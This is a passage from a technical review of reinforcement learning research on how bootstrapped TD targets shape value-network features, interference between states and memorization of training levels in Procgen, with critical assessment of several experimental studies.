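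Holding one-step targets fixed can remove the effect. Deep Q-learning usually computes its bootstrapped estimates with a target network, a copy of the value network that is refreshed at intervals. If the value network fitted these targets exactly before each refresh, the error along a pattern would be multiplied by $\gamma m$ each time, which is 0.99 for the average and $-0.99$ for the difference. The error in the difference would alternate in sign but shrink just as slowly as the error in the average. The prediction that jagged patterns come first therefore assumes that targets change before the network has finished fitting them. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) analyses the choice of interval for tabular Q-learning and finds that it should grow geometrically during training. That result concerns convergence and does not address damage to features, since tabular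 methods have none.

### Episodes in which no state repeats

The eigenvector analysis makes three assumptions that do not hold for an agent learning to play Procgen. It assumes that the policy is fixed, so neither $P$ nor the true values change. It gives all states equal weight, whereas a real agent sees some far more often than others (Lyle and colleagues say the extension to unequal weights is straightforward). It also assumes that $P$ is diagonalizable with real eigenvalues, meaning that it has a full set of eigenvectors like those of the A–B chain.

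That last assumption fails in a very ordinary case. In a one-way corridor, the agent never returns to a state it has left, every eigenvalue is 0, and there are too few eigenvectors to describe a general value function. Lyle notes that analogous results hold for groups of states patterns called Jordan blocks, but a corridor is simple enough to solve directly. Let the reward be 10 for leaving the last state, and let all estimates start at zero. The estimate $k$ steps before the last state is then

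$$V_k(t) = 10\gamma^k \,\Pr[N_t > k],$$

where $N_t$ is a Poisson random variable with mean $t$, the number of events by time $t$ when they arrive at random at a rate of one per unit. Value spreads backwards from the goal at about one state per unit of time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last state has reached 9.93 after five units, but the state ten steps earlier stands at 0.12 instead of 9.04. The estimates drop steeply where the true values are almost flat. Early TD estimates are thus more jagged than the true values even in a case that the eigenvectors cannot describe.

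With $\lambda$-returns, value spreads at about $1/(1-\lambda)$ states per unit of time, or 20 states at $\lambda = 0.95$. A state 50 steps from the goal then gets halfway to its true value in about 3 units, compared with 51 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.7 for Monte Carlo learning. The discount factor does not affect this comparison. Because Procgen episodes end, the corridor is probably a better model of them than an endless chain. It suggests a mild delay for short levels and a delay of around 25 units for states 500 steps from a reward.

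The analysis also supports fewer conclusions about levels than about states. An agent cannot move from one level to another during an episode, so no transition connects them. Suppose two levels are separate copies of the A–B chain with different rewards. A function that is constant within each level but differs between them is perfectly smooth by the definition above, and one-step TD learns that difference at the slow rate of 0.01. In this example, early TD targets push a network to distinguish states within a level, and only later targets push it to distinguish the levels. In levels that end, early targets can instead exaggerate the difference between two opening screens, as in the Ninja example.

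### Networks have the opposite bias

Unlike a table, a neural network fits smooth functions more easily than jagged ones. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, found that networks underfit the parts of a value function that vary rapidly across inputs. This seems to contradict the claim that TD learning fits jagged parts first.

In the test environment, a state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals that number. Each of the two actions moves the agent according to a random zigzag function with ten turning points. A network with four layers of 400 units, trained on bootstrapped targets for 400 passes through the data, produced a value function that was much too smooth. The same network had this problem even when trained directly on the true values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. A twelve-layer network did no better,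 but training the four-layer network for 2,000 passes gave a good fit.

The explanation is spectral bias. Gradient descent reduces the error along each pattern at a rate that depends on the network, and for ordinary networks this rate falls quickly as the pattern varies more rapidly across inputs. The true values were also inherently hard to fit. As Yang and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99, the values of nearby states differed more, because values with a high discount factor depend on applying the zigzag many times.

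Yang and colleagues call states neighbours when their inputs are similar, whereas Lyle and colleagues call them neighbours when one follows the other. These meanings differ in the zigzag, where two almost identical numbers soon lead to very different ones. A value function can be jagged over inputs but smooth over transitions, in which case the two biases don't conflict. They do compete in environments where the two kinds of smoothness agree, which Lyle and colleagues expect of most environments of interest. Consecutive frames of a game, for example, tend to look alike.

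The A–B chain shows how strong the network's bias must be to win. For small updates, a network's predictions follow

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = K\,(R + \gamma P V - V), \qquad K(s,s') = \nabla_\theta V(s)^{\top}\nabla_\theta V(s').$$

The kernel matrix $K$ contains the function interference between every pair of states. In the limit of infinite width, it stays constant during training. Suppose the gradients at A and B have length 1 and inner product $c$. The network then multiplies the rate for the average by $1+c$ and the rate for the difference by $1-c$. Under Monte Carlo learning, the network learns the average first for any positive $c$. Under one-step TD learning with $\gamma = 0.99$, the rates are $0.01(1+c)$ and $1.99(1-c)$, so the network learns the average first only if $c$ exceeds 0.99. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this threshold is 0.72 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.96 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

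So both findings can hold even where the two kinds of smoothness coincide. A network will learn the differences between successive states first if it already separates those states, but will smooth over the differences, despite TD learning, if it treats the states as nearly identical. Overlaps above 0.96 are plausible for two frames that differ in a few pixels, so it is hard to predict from theory alone which bias dominates on Procgen.

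An observation by Yang and colleagues fits the eigenvector analysis well. When they used a target network, the learned values kept a large constant offset from the true ones, and the offset disappeared when they removed the target network. A constant is the smoothest possible pattern, so bootstrapping should correct it last, and the target network slows the correction further because it is a delayed copy.

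Their remedy was to pass the inputs through sine waves of adjustable frequency before the first layer, which makes each update more local. The modified network fitted the test environment in 400 passes. When trained without a target network on eight simulated control tasks, it lost only a little performance on seven, while ordinary networks failed on all eight. More local updates helped here because the networks had been too smooth to represent the values. None of these tests used unseen levels, where local updates could do harm.

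### Unseen states can affect training

In supervised learning, a network's predictions on test examples have no influence on its training. With bootstrapping they can. Lyle and colleagues show that the prediction at a state $s'$ that the agent never trains on changes as

$$\frac{dV(s')}{dt} = \sum_{s \in \text{train}} K(s',s)\,\delta(s),$$

where $\delta(s)$ is the expected TD error at a training state. That error contains the estimate for the next state, which may itself be one that the agent never trains on. A mistake there enters the target, the target changes the network, and the network changes the mistake.

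Suppose there is a single training state whose only successor is unseen. Let the gradient at the training state have length 1, and let $\kappa$ be its inner product with the gradient at the successor. Each update moves the successor's estimate $\kappa$ times as far as the training state's, so the TD error shrinks at a rate of $1-\gamma\kappa$. A larger overlap $\kappa$ therefore carries more learning to the unseen state but slows training. With no overlap, the rate is 1 and the successor's estimate doesn't change. With $\kappa = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the successor's estimate moves almost as far as the training state's, but the rate is only 0.11. If $\kappa$ exceeds $1/\gamma$, the error grows without limit.

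Lyle and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on a loop of 50 states with a reward at state 25. They trained on only the first 40 states, using kernels that ranged from very local to very broad. Local kernels fitted the training states easily but predicted zero everywhere else. With Monte Carlo targets, the broadest kernel had a lower error on the unseen states but blurred the jump in value at the reward. With TD targets and $\gamma = 0.99$, the broadest kernel's predictions diverged.

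The stability condition that Yang and colleagues quote from a 2019 paper by Achiam, Knight and Abbeel supports the same conclusion. If all states are visited equally often, it guarantees convergence when each state's total overlap with all the others is at most $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ of its overlap with itself. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is about 0.5%, so a network that meets it is close to a lookup table. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and training often works when it fails.

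This feedback can arise only when the successor of a training state is missing from the data. Procgen's test levels don't cause it, because no transition in the training data leads into them. According to Lyle, successors can be missing when an agent trains on stored past transitions after some have been removed, or when the policy in the target differs from the one that collected the data. PPO trains on nearly unbroken stretches of its own play, so it should rarely have this problem.

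A smooth kernel can generalize only smooth patterns to unseen states, and TD targets acquire those patterns late. Lyle and colleagues tested this on random walks over randomly generated graphs, using a kernel built from the 20 smoothest eigenvectors. They fitted it to the values of some states and measured its error on the rest. Adding training states improved its predictions when the targets were the true values, but not when they contained only the 20 most jagged patterns. Returns over few steps behaved much like the jagged targets, and returns over more steps behaved much like the true values. This is a direct argument against short bootstrapped targets, but only while they lack the smooth patterns, because a kernel that does not change during training can still learn those patterns once the targets contain them.

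### From early targets to lasting features

Lasting memorization requires the network's features to change. To study this, Lyle and colleagues compared gradient descent in finite steps with the idealized continuous process. To second order, finite steps behave like the continuous process with extra terms that grow with the step size. One term penalizes the squared length of the gradient, a known effect in supervised learning. Another accounts for how updates move the TD targets, and it partly cancels the penalty along smooth patterns.

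Lyle and colleagues infer that the penalty discourages interference, because early TD errors vary abruptly between states. Writing out the squared length shows what the inference depends on:

$$\Bigl\|\sum_s \delta(s)\nabla_\theta V(s)\Bigr\|^2 = \sum_{s,s'}\delta(s)\,\delta(s')\,\nabla_\theta V(s)^{\top}\nabla_\theta V(s').$$

Reducing the overlap between two states' gradients reduces the penalty if their TD errors have the same sign, but increases it if the errors have opposite signs. Neighbouring states have errors of opposite sign when the errors are jagged, which is the case that matters most here, so the penalty does not favour separating their gradients.

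Lyle and colleagues also touch on a better reason to expect less interference. If two neighbouring states have the same gradient, and one's value estimate has to rise by as much as the other's has to fall, the two updates cancel and the network learns nothing. It can fit targets that differ sharply between neighbouring states only by making their gradients different. This makes weaker interference plausible but does not prove it, and Lyle acknowledges that the penalty's effect on interference is hard to derive and turns to experiments for support. By this argument, interference should weaken in games with frequent rewards, where early targets vary a lot, but not in games where the agent finds no reward and targets stay flat.

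Lyle and colleagues tested whether training on better targets undoes any separation of states caused by fitting jagged ones. Without using reinforcement learning, they trained networks on rapidly oscillating sine waves, as stand-ins for early TD targets, and then trained the same networks on a value function. They measured the error on the training states and on a finer grid of states between them. Networks trained first on the rapid oscillations interpolated badly, even though their final targets were correct.

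Neither stage of this test used bootstrapping, so it supports the claim that moving targets that are jagged early in training can harm later generalization, whether bootstrapping or something else produces them. The sine waves were a deliberate extreme, though, and the rates above suggest that $\lambda$-returns at 0.95 are much closer to the true values from the start than one-step targets are. The test does not show how jagged targets have to be, or for how long, before the harm lasts.

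### Incomplete targets can also teach useful features

The more recent *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about early TD targets. It studies critics with a single hidden layer in purpose-built environments. Each episode has a fixed number of stages $H$, and each stage has its own critic. The observation is a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and rewards and transitions depend on it through quadratic functions unknown to the agent. The agent acts at random. After each batch of new episodes, every critic takes one gradient step towards one-step TD targets, which are computed using the critics from before that step.

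Li and colleagues prove that if the target for a stage carries a strong enough signal, the first update moves the hidden features towards the relevant quadratic functions. Training the features along with the output layer also reduces the prediction error more than training the output layer alone. An earlier stage that has no reward of its own can learn useful features from a later critic long before that critic is accurate. The initial error then shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, on a scale proportional to $Hd$, leaving some error from sampling and the finite width of the network. The guarantee ignores errors that shift the values of all actions equally, since these do not affect which action has the highest estimated value.

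This rules out the strong claim that unfinished bootstrapped targets can never teach features that many states share. But the problem that Lyle and colleagues describe cannot arise in the environments the theorems cover. Every transition there scatters the agent widely over the sphere, which averages out sharp variation in the critic's predictions. The expected target is therefore always a constant plus a quadratic function of the current observation, whatever the critic predicts for the next state. In a fixed Procgen level, an action has one definite result, so sharp variation in the critic's predictions passes directly into the target. The theorems also concern new episodes from the same environment, with no separate set of training levels that a critic could memorize.

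## Experiments that measure how updates spread between states

Several groups have measured whether real value networks treat neighbouring states separately or alike, because theory does not settle the question. They typically update a network on one state and record what changes at others. Some found that TD learning makes states too independent, while others found that it makes them too similar.

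### Agents that uncover pictures

Bengio and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with ordinary classification on the same pictures, taken from SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object). The agent first sees only an 8 × 8 pixel window at the centre of a picture. Four actions move the window by 8 pixels and uncover more of the picture, and ten others each name a class. The episode ends when the agent names the right class or after 20 steps. Each picture serves as a level, so agents and classifiers both have a generalization gap between training and test pictures.

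Bengio and colleagues trained classifiers and two kinds of agent on training sets of 20 to 50,000 images. The value-based agents used Double DQN, a variant of deep Q-learning, which estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action and bootstraps from the next action with the highest estimate. The others used REINFORCE, which needs no value estimates because it scales each change to the policy by the return that followed. They also trained networks on two regression tasks, using robot arm data and California house prices. For every network, they measured function interference, the inner product of the output's gradients at two examples, and correlated it with the generalization gap.

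| | All training-set sizes together | One training-set size at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | above 0.9 | mostly positive |
| Double DQN | negative but weak | strongly negative, given enough pictures |
| REINFORCE | positive, weaker than for classification | weak, except −0.60 on CIFAR10 with 100 pictures |
| Regression | negative but weak | positive at some sizes, none for the robot arm with all the data |

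A negative correlation is what memorization predicts, since it means that networks with less interference had larger gaps.

We can learn little about bootstrapping from the first column. The number of training pictures almost determines the gap (their correlation is below −0.91 in every experiment except REINFORCE, where it is slightly weaker), so pooling the sizes mixes the effect of interference with the effect of more data. Regression gives the same weak negative result as Double DQN, although it uses neither bootstrapping nor moving targets, so the result could come from predicting numbers instead of classes.

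At a fixed training-set size, Double DQN does differ from the alternatives. But the networks in each comparison differ mainly in width and depth, and larger networks had less interference in the value-based runs and more in classification. The strong negative correlation between interference and the gap may largely reflect larger networks having less interference and larger gaps. Double DQN also differs from the alternatives in both its loss and its use of bootstrapping. A value network trained on Monte Carlo returns from the same picture game would have been a cleaner control.

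### How far an update reaches in Atari games

The Atari experiments come closer to that control. Bengio and colleagues recorded the play of a well-trained agent in MsPacman, Asterix and Seaquest, and trained new value networks on the recordings. After an update on one moment of play, they measured how much the TD loss fell at moments up to 30 steps before and after it. To first order, the fall at state $y$ after an update on state $x$ is proportional to

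$$\delta_x\,\delta_y\,\nabla_\theta V(x)^{\top}\nabla_\theta V(y),$$

the function interference multiplied by both TD errors.

The experiments used three training targets fixed in advance: the Monte Carlo return, the output of the expert's finished value network, and a one-step target that took its next-state estimate from that network. With all three, an update usually helped the surrounding states, especially those within 10 steps. The two targets based on the finished network gave almost the same curve, so the one-step form of a TD target is harmless when its next-state estimate is already good.

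When the networks bootstrapped from their own estimates instead, the benefit to neighbouring states was more than ten times smaller and faded sooner. It was slightly negative with plain gradient descent and RMSProp, two of the optimizers tested. Agents learning to play from scratch showed a somewhat larger benefit than networks learning from the recordings, so TD updates can do little for neighbouring states even when the policy isn't changing.

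The tenfold difference could come from the size of the errors rather than from how much the network shares between states. The formula multiplies two errors, so errors a third as large would shrink the benefit ninefold even if the gradients stayed the same. TD errors are often small early in training, when both the prediction and the bootstrapped estimate are near zero.

Another experiment avoids this problem by using cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length. Bengio and colleagues trained networks on the MsPacman recordings with $\lambda$-returns. The closer $\lambda$ was to 1, the more similar the gradients were at neighbouring moments, and the more the loss fell at those moments. For high enough $\lambda$, it fell more than under Q-learning. The recordings and the values to be learned were the same throughout, so this is the study's best evidence that bootstrapping itself weakens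 the sharing of updates. However, raising $\lambda$ also steadies the targets, and the result comes from one game with five runs per setting.

### TD errors of opposite sign

Bengio and colleagues explain the weak sharing by the signs of the TD errors. Consider a stretch of play with no rewards and no discounting, and two sets of value estimates for six successive states:

- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
- 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2

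In both sets, each estimate differs from the next by 1, so the TD errors have the same size. In the first set, every estimate is below its target. If the states' gradients overlap almost completely, raising one estimate also raises the others, so they all improve. In the second set, the estimates are alternately too low and too high, so the same update improves half of them and worsens the other half.

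The errors in bootstrapped targets can easily change sign from one state to the next, even between visually similar states whose gradients overlap.

To test this, Bengio and colleagues measured how much the sign of the TD error varied within windows of five steps in MsPacman. Networks with more function interference tended to have more variable signs, with a correlation of 0.71, and networks high in both scored much worse on the game they were trained on. A much smaller learning rate reduced the damage but required more updates. These results fit a trade-off in which memorization protects a network from inconsistent targets, though the correlation doesn't establish whether interference or sign changes caused the low scores.

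It also leaves open how the features change. Bengio and colleagues derived an expression for how interference changes after an update and argued that similar states with errors of opposite sign will lose interference. Part of the expression describes changes in the errors. The part that describes the features depends on the network's curvature, so its sign is not obvious. They acknowledge that a full account of the mechanism "remains elusive".

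### Update rank

Lyle and colleagues looked at many states at once. They sample $k$ transitions and take one optimizer step on transition $i$, starting from the current parameters $\theta$, to obtain new parameters $\theta_i$. They then record how the prediction changed at every sampled state:

$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j).$$

They return to $\theta$ and repeat this for each transition. Row $i$ of the finished matrix shows how an update on transition $i$ affects every state. A lookup table gives a full-rank matrix whose only nonzero entries are on the diagonal. With a single-parameter model, all rows are multiples of one another, so the rank is 1. The update rank is the number of singular values larger than a tenth of the largest one.

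The measure includes the effects of the optimizer's momentum and adaptive step sizes, which gradient products leave out, but its cut-off at a tenth makes it coarse. With 100 states, equal errors, plain gradient steps and the same overlap between every pair of gradients, the update rank is 1 if the overlap is 10 per cent of each gradient's squared length and 100 if it is 5 per cent.

Unequal TD errors also distort the update rank. Suppose a true lookup table has a TD error of 10 at five states and 0.5 at the other 95. The small errors produce singular values below the cut-off, so the table gets an update rank of 5 instead of 100.

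Lyle and colleagues first applied the measure to deep Q-networks on Atari. Randomly initialized networks had a low update rank. In games with frequent rewards, the rank rose well above that level within 5 million frames, and the matrices began to resemble those of a lookup table. Networks trained without any reward kept a low rank. Lyle and colleagues had predicted this pattern because early TD targets are jagged. But frequent rewards also produce sizeable errors at more states, which can raise the update rank without any change in the features, as happens with a lookup table.

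The update rank can also rise without bootstrapping. When Lyle and colleagues trained newly initialized networks to reproduce the fixed outputs of a finished Q-network, the update rank began well below that of the finished network and rose during training. Fitting any complicated function probably requires a network to distinguish more states than it could at initialization. The rank stayed lowest when the networks learned only advantages (here, each action's value minus the average over actions), which suggests that the content of the target matters as well.

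An experiment on actor-critic agents compared ordinary PPO with DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus's agent, whose actor and critic share no parameters. Both trained on 10 levels of each Procgen game, with four seeds. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank in every game early in training, and often still had it at the end. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, DAAC's actor had a clearly lower update rank than PPO's actor early in training.

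The comparison between actor and critic is biased because their matrices measure change differently. The critic's matrix records whether each prediction rose or fell, while the actors' matrices record only the size of the change in action probabilities. If every update changed every output by the same amount but in random directions, the critic's matrix would have a high rank and the actor's a rank of exactly 1. The comparison between the two actors avoids this bias, so it is better evidence that value gradients increase the update rank of a shared encoder.

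In some games, the actors' rank later exceeded that of DAAC's critic, even though the measure is biased toward low ranks for actors. Policy learning can therefore also lead to updates that spread little between states, as expected if an agent benefits from memorizing what to do in each of 10 levels. The effect specific to TD learning is clearest early in training, which is also when its targets should be most jagged according to the theory.

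### Stiffness falls as training levels are added

All of these measurements concern states the agent trains on. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* adds a link to the number of levels. It reports the stiffness of value networks, which is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the value loss at two states. The agents used phasic policy gradient (PPG), a method with separate encoders for the policy and the value function, and trained for 8 million steps on between 1 and 200 levels of each Procgen game. Average stiffness over all pairs in samples of 16,384 states fell in most games as levels were added. (A critic trained less often but on more data was stiffer in 12 of the 16 games.)

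According to the paper, spreading the same number of steps over more levels gives the agent less experience of each one, so the network relies more on memorization. Yet agents trained on more levels do better on new ones. If low stiffness meant poor generalization, they should do worse.

Part of the fall may come from averaging across pairs of states. With $n$ equally common levels, two randomly chosen states come from the same level with probability $1/n$. As a made-up example, suppose stiffness is 0.3 within a level and 0.05 between levels, however many levels there are. The average is then 0.30 with one level, 0.075 with ten and 0.051 with 200. It falls by about five-sixths even though the stiffness between any two given states stays the same. Averaging separately over pairs within a level and pairs across levels would remove this effect.

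Stiffness also depends on the signs of the errors. For a squared loss, it equals the cosine similarity of the value gradients, with the sign reversed when one prediction is too high and the other too low. If every pair of value gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.5 and 70 per cent of predictions are too low, the average stiffness is 0.08. If half are too low, it is 0. Adding levels with different lengths and difficulties could therefore lower the average stiffness by mixing the signs of the errors more evenly, without making the network's features any more specific to a level.

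An agent trained on more levels could play better even if its critic did memorize more. Additional levels make it harder for any network to rely on an accidental feature such as a background colour, and they cover more of the situations that a new level might contain. PPG's policy also has its own encoder. Stiffness can be useful for comparing two methods trained on the same levels, but it is a poor guide to which of two training sets will produce the better agent.

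### When bootstrapping makes states too similar

A second line of research found almost the opposite problem. It mostly concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) examined the features in a Q-network's last hidden layer. It put the features of many state-action pairs into a matrix and defined the matrix's effective rank as the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99 per cent of the total. The effective rank is close to the number of features if the network maps different states to unrelated features, and small if it maps many states to combinations of a few patterns.

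After an initial period of learning, the features' effective rank fell steeply. On Atari, networks with 512 features often ended with only 20 to 100 active directions, and performance generally declined as the rank fell. Taking more gradient steps on the same data made the rank fall further, including when agents collected new data as they learned. In a small gridworld where the correct values were known, the features gradually lost the ability to represent them.

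Kumar and colleagues then varied the possible causes. The rank still collapsed when they restarted the network from random parameters before each round of fitting, so the collapse did not require traces of earlier targets in the parameters. The rank also fell when they fixed the policy. The collapse disappeared when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns. These experiments separate bootstrapping from the other two candidate causes unusually well, but they show harm from the network distinguishing too few states rather than too many.

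The follow-up by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, narrows the diagnosis. They trained Q-networks on 1 per cent of the recorded experience of deep Q-learning agents in two Atari games and tracked the dot product between the features of successive state-action pairs. There were four ways to set the target:

| Training method | Estimate used in the target | Feature dot products |
|---|---|---|
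| Monte Carlo regression | none | low and flat |
| Offline SARSA | value of the next action in the recording | low and fairly flat |
| TD learning | average value of actions the recorded policy might take | rising |
| Q-learning | value of the action that looks best | rising |

Offline SARSA also bootstraps, so bootstrapping alone did not cause the dot products to rise. Unlike offline SARSA, whose next state-action pairs are in the data, the methods with rising dot products used next actions that might not appear there. The values of any missing actions enter the targets although the network never trains on those actions, as with the unseen successor states that Lyle and colleagues analysed.

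The average predicted value stabilised while the dot products kept growing. To explain the growth, Kumar and colleagues analysed noisy updates around parameters that already satisfy every TD target. In their model, the noise favours solutions in which successive state-action pairs have aligned gradients. They then added DR3, a penalty on the feature dot products, to existing offline methods. They report an improvement of about 60 per cent on the harder tasks in D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, which is evidence that the similarity was harmful and not just a by-product of training.

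PPO should be much less prone to this problem because it trains on nearly unbroken trajectories from its own policy. In this respect it is more like offline SARSA than Q-learning.

### Interference as harm

Neither more nor less sharing is good in itself, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, count only damage. They compare the squared TD error before and after an update, averaged over a varied sample of past transitions, and define

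$$\text{update interference} = \max\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta_{\text{after}}^2 - \delta_{\text{before}}^2\bigr],\,0\Bigr).$$

An update that helps on average scores zero, even if it harms some states.

They tested the measure on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-part pendulum. They used deep Q-learning and held the data-collecting policy fixed for 100 to 400 steps at a time. Across 360 agents with target networks, those with more interference also fell further below their best earlier performance. Agents without target networks had more interference and were often too unstable for the measure to be informative.

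Wider networks had more interference, whereas Bengio and colleagues found less interference in larger networks trained by TD. Both results can be true because they define interference differently. In a wide network, most gradients could overlap little, yet updates could still do more damage where gradients do overlap.

Liu and colleagues also trained networks with an objective that rewards low TD error across the whole sample after several updates. Without target networks, this reduced interference and improved returns in both tasks. Training the network to align its gradients worked less well, which is a reason not to treat gradient similarity as a goal. Their interference measure can't identify memorization, because with fixed targets and small steps, a lookup table and a network whose every update helps all states both score zero. They also did not test agents on new levels.

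### Whether the results conflict

The disagreement is mostly about what bootstrapping does to a network, since the studies measure different parts of it. If the value is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, $V(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$, then

$$\nabla_\theta V(s)^{\top}\nabla_\theta V(s') = \phi(s)^{\top}\phi(s') + \text{a contribution from the earlier layers}.$$

The dot product in the DR3 experiments is thus one component of function interference, so function interference rises with it unless the earlier layers offset the increase. Such a rise seems hard to reconcile with the finding that Q-learning updates barely help neighbouring states in Atari.

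Almost complete overlap could also produce a small benefit. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, two successive states both have estimates 1 below their targets, and an update raises every nearby estimate by 0.1. The bootstrapped targets rise by 0.099, so the TD errors shrink by only 0.001. Bengio and colleagues use the current network for both the estimate and the target in their TD loss, so a small fall in that loss could mean that updates barely spread between neighbouring states or that they spread almost completely. The cosine similarities in MsPacman suggest that updates spread weakly, but they too may reflect errors having different signs.

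A high update rank and a low feature rank can also occur together. The last layer's contribution to the update matrix cannot have a higher exact rank than the features, but earlier layers can raise the matrix's total rank, and 20 to 100 feature directions are enough for many states to change separately. The two ranks are also calculated with different cut-offs. Timing may matter too. Lyle and colleagues saw the update rank rise in the first few million frames of online play, while the feature rank collapsed after an initial learning period, and did so fastest when data was heavily reused. A network might separate states early to fit jagged targets and merge too many of them later.

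The MsPacman experiment with $\lambda$-returns gives some direct evidence that the two problems are not opposites. As $\lambda$ increased, gradients at neighbouring moments became more similar, and the singular values of the last hidden layer became larger and more widely spread. With less bootstrapping, the networks apparently used more of their features and shared more of what they learned between neighbouring states.

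## What trained value networks encode about timers, backgrounds and level identity

Interference measurements show how a network responds to updates, but not what its features represent after training. If the Ninja argument is right, a critic trained on a few hundred levels should predict how much of a level is left even when the screen does not show it, by using details such as the background. Researchers have looked for this in trained agents by plotting value predictions, estimating how much information the features contain about the level, and tracing predictions back to objects on the screen.

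### Predicted value over an episode

Raileanu and Fergus plotted the value that several agents predicted at each step of a single Ninja level. The prediction rose in an almost straight line from the start to the goal for a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, but not for one trained on 10,000. They found the same contrast in CoinRun, Climber and Jumper, using one level of each. The predictions of PPG agents trained on 200 levels resembled those of the 200-level PPO agents.

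An accurate critic should produce a nearly straight line. If the agent is certain to reach the goal at step $T$, the true value at step $t$ is $10\gamma^{T-t}$. In a 50-step level with $\gamma = 0.999$, this rises from 9.51 to 10 with barely any curvature. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that the 200-level agent has memorized the number of steps left, because the screen doesn't show that number. That is plausible, but a Ninja agent also fails some levels, so the true value also rises as it gets past the hazards. A critic could instead track progress using a cue that works in every level. Curves from unseen levels would help distinguish these explanations, since a memorized length should not carry over to them.

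A CoinRun agent gives cleaner evidence. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that the value function of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly, and they also suspected that it had memorized the time to the end. Because their 100-level agents completed more than 99.9 per cent of training levels, the risk of failure hardly affected the true value, and almost all of its rise must have come from the shrinking number of steps left.

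Raileanu and Fergus also plotted the advantages predicted by DAAC, which trains its actor's encoder to predict advantages instead of values. These showed no clear trend over the episode. But the advantages of all actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero in every state:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a) = 0.$$

Accurate advantage predictions should therefore show little trend even if the encoder represents the time left perfectly. The flat curve supports the claim that predicting advantages doesn't require this information, but it can't show that the encoder lacks it.

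DAAC's separate critic showed the linear trend. If its target was the full discounted return, as Raileanu and Fergus write, the trend can arise without bootstrapping.

In another measurement covering more levels, they calculated the standard deviation of the predicted values across the opening screens of 200 levels of Climber, Jumper and Ninja. All the agents had trained on these 200 levels, but some had also trained on thousands of others. In general, the more levels an agent had trained on, the less its predictions varied. We would expect this if critics trained on few levels memorize a value for each opening screen. However, the agents also play differently, so the true values may vary less for some agents than for others. Comparing each prediction with the return that the same agent went on to collect would separate the two explanations.

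### Value loss and test scores

Raileanu and Fergus offer a correlation as further evidence that accurate values can harm generalization. They trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. In most games, agents with a higher value loss at the end of training scored higher on the full distribution of levels. They contrast this with training on a single environment, where a lower value loss usually accompanies better play.

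The number of training levels explains both trends. More levels make it harder to rely on accidental features, which raises the test score. They also make values harder to memorize, which raises the value loss. Every agent trained for 25 million steps, so the 200-level agents averaged 125,000 steps per level and the 10,000-level agents averaged 2,500. The same correlation would appear across the six agents even if value accuracy had no effect on the policy.

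Better play could also raise the value loss directly. In a game like Plunder, where scores vary widely, an agent that scores more may have larger and more variable returns to predict. Normalizing rewards reduces this effect but may not remove it.

The rise in value loss supports part of the original argument, because a low loss on 200 levels and a higher one on 10,000 are consistent with a critic that memorizes when there are few enough levels. The losses don't show whether this memorization harms the policy. To test that, researchers would have to vary the accuracy of the value function while keeping the training levels the same.

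### How much the features reveal about the level

To measure level information directly, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO on 200 levels of each Procgen game, once with a shared encoder and once with separate encoders, and estimated four kinds of mutual information after training. In the table, $Z$ is the features at one step, $Z'$ the features at the next step, and $A$ the action taken between them. The percentages compare each separate encoder with the shared one.

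| Quantity | What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | the return that the agent goes on to collect | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | which action led from one step to the next | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | what the features will be at the next step | −96% | +324% |

The first row matches the prediction that critics need more level-specific information than actors. By the same estimates, a shared encoder kept 65 per cent of the level information available in the images, a separate actor kept 52 per cent and a separate critic kept 88 per cent. The separate actor kept this much even though its encoder was trained without a value loss, perhaps partly because the policy needs to represent the layout, which also differs between levels. An untrained encoder would also preserve some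 level information, so these percentages don't show how much training added.

The second row is more surprising, because the separate actor's features contained more information about value than the shared encoder's, although they were not trained to predict it. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the images that these agents collected, which were themselves more informative about value. The actor's encoder kept about 90 per cent of that information in both cases. Features can contain more information about value and less about the level because some cues to value work in every level.

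The last two rows also fit the different information that the actor and critic need. The actor has to distinguish situations that call for different actions, but it can discard most of the information that would help predict the next step. The critic predicts values, and successive values are closely related, so features that predict one tend to help predict the next.

The experiment that separated the encoders also changed the number of training passes. The shared network made three passes over each batch of data for both the policy and the value function, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic made nine. This change could reduce the level information in the actor's features and increase it in the critic's, even if policy and value learning did not differ. Comparing an actor and critic trained for the same number of passes would be fairer.

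The pattern also changes with the algorithm. In PPG, a separate actor encoder kept 75.5 per cent of the available level information, and a shared encoder kept 70.0 per cent. PPG regularly trains the actor's encoder to predict values on large batches even when the critic has its own encoder, so value learning may keep the level information there. PPG still generalized well, and in Raileanu and Fergus's runs its average score on the full distribution of levels was 52 per cent higher than PPO's. So the amount of level information in an encoder is a poor guide to which of two algorithms will do better on new levels.

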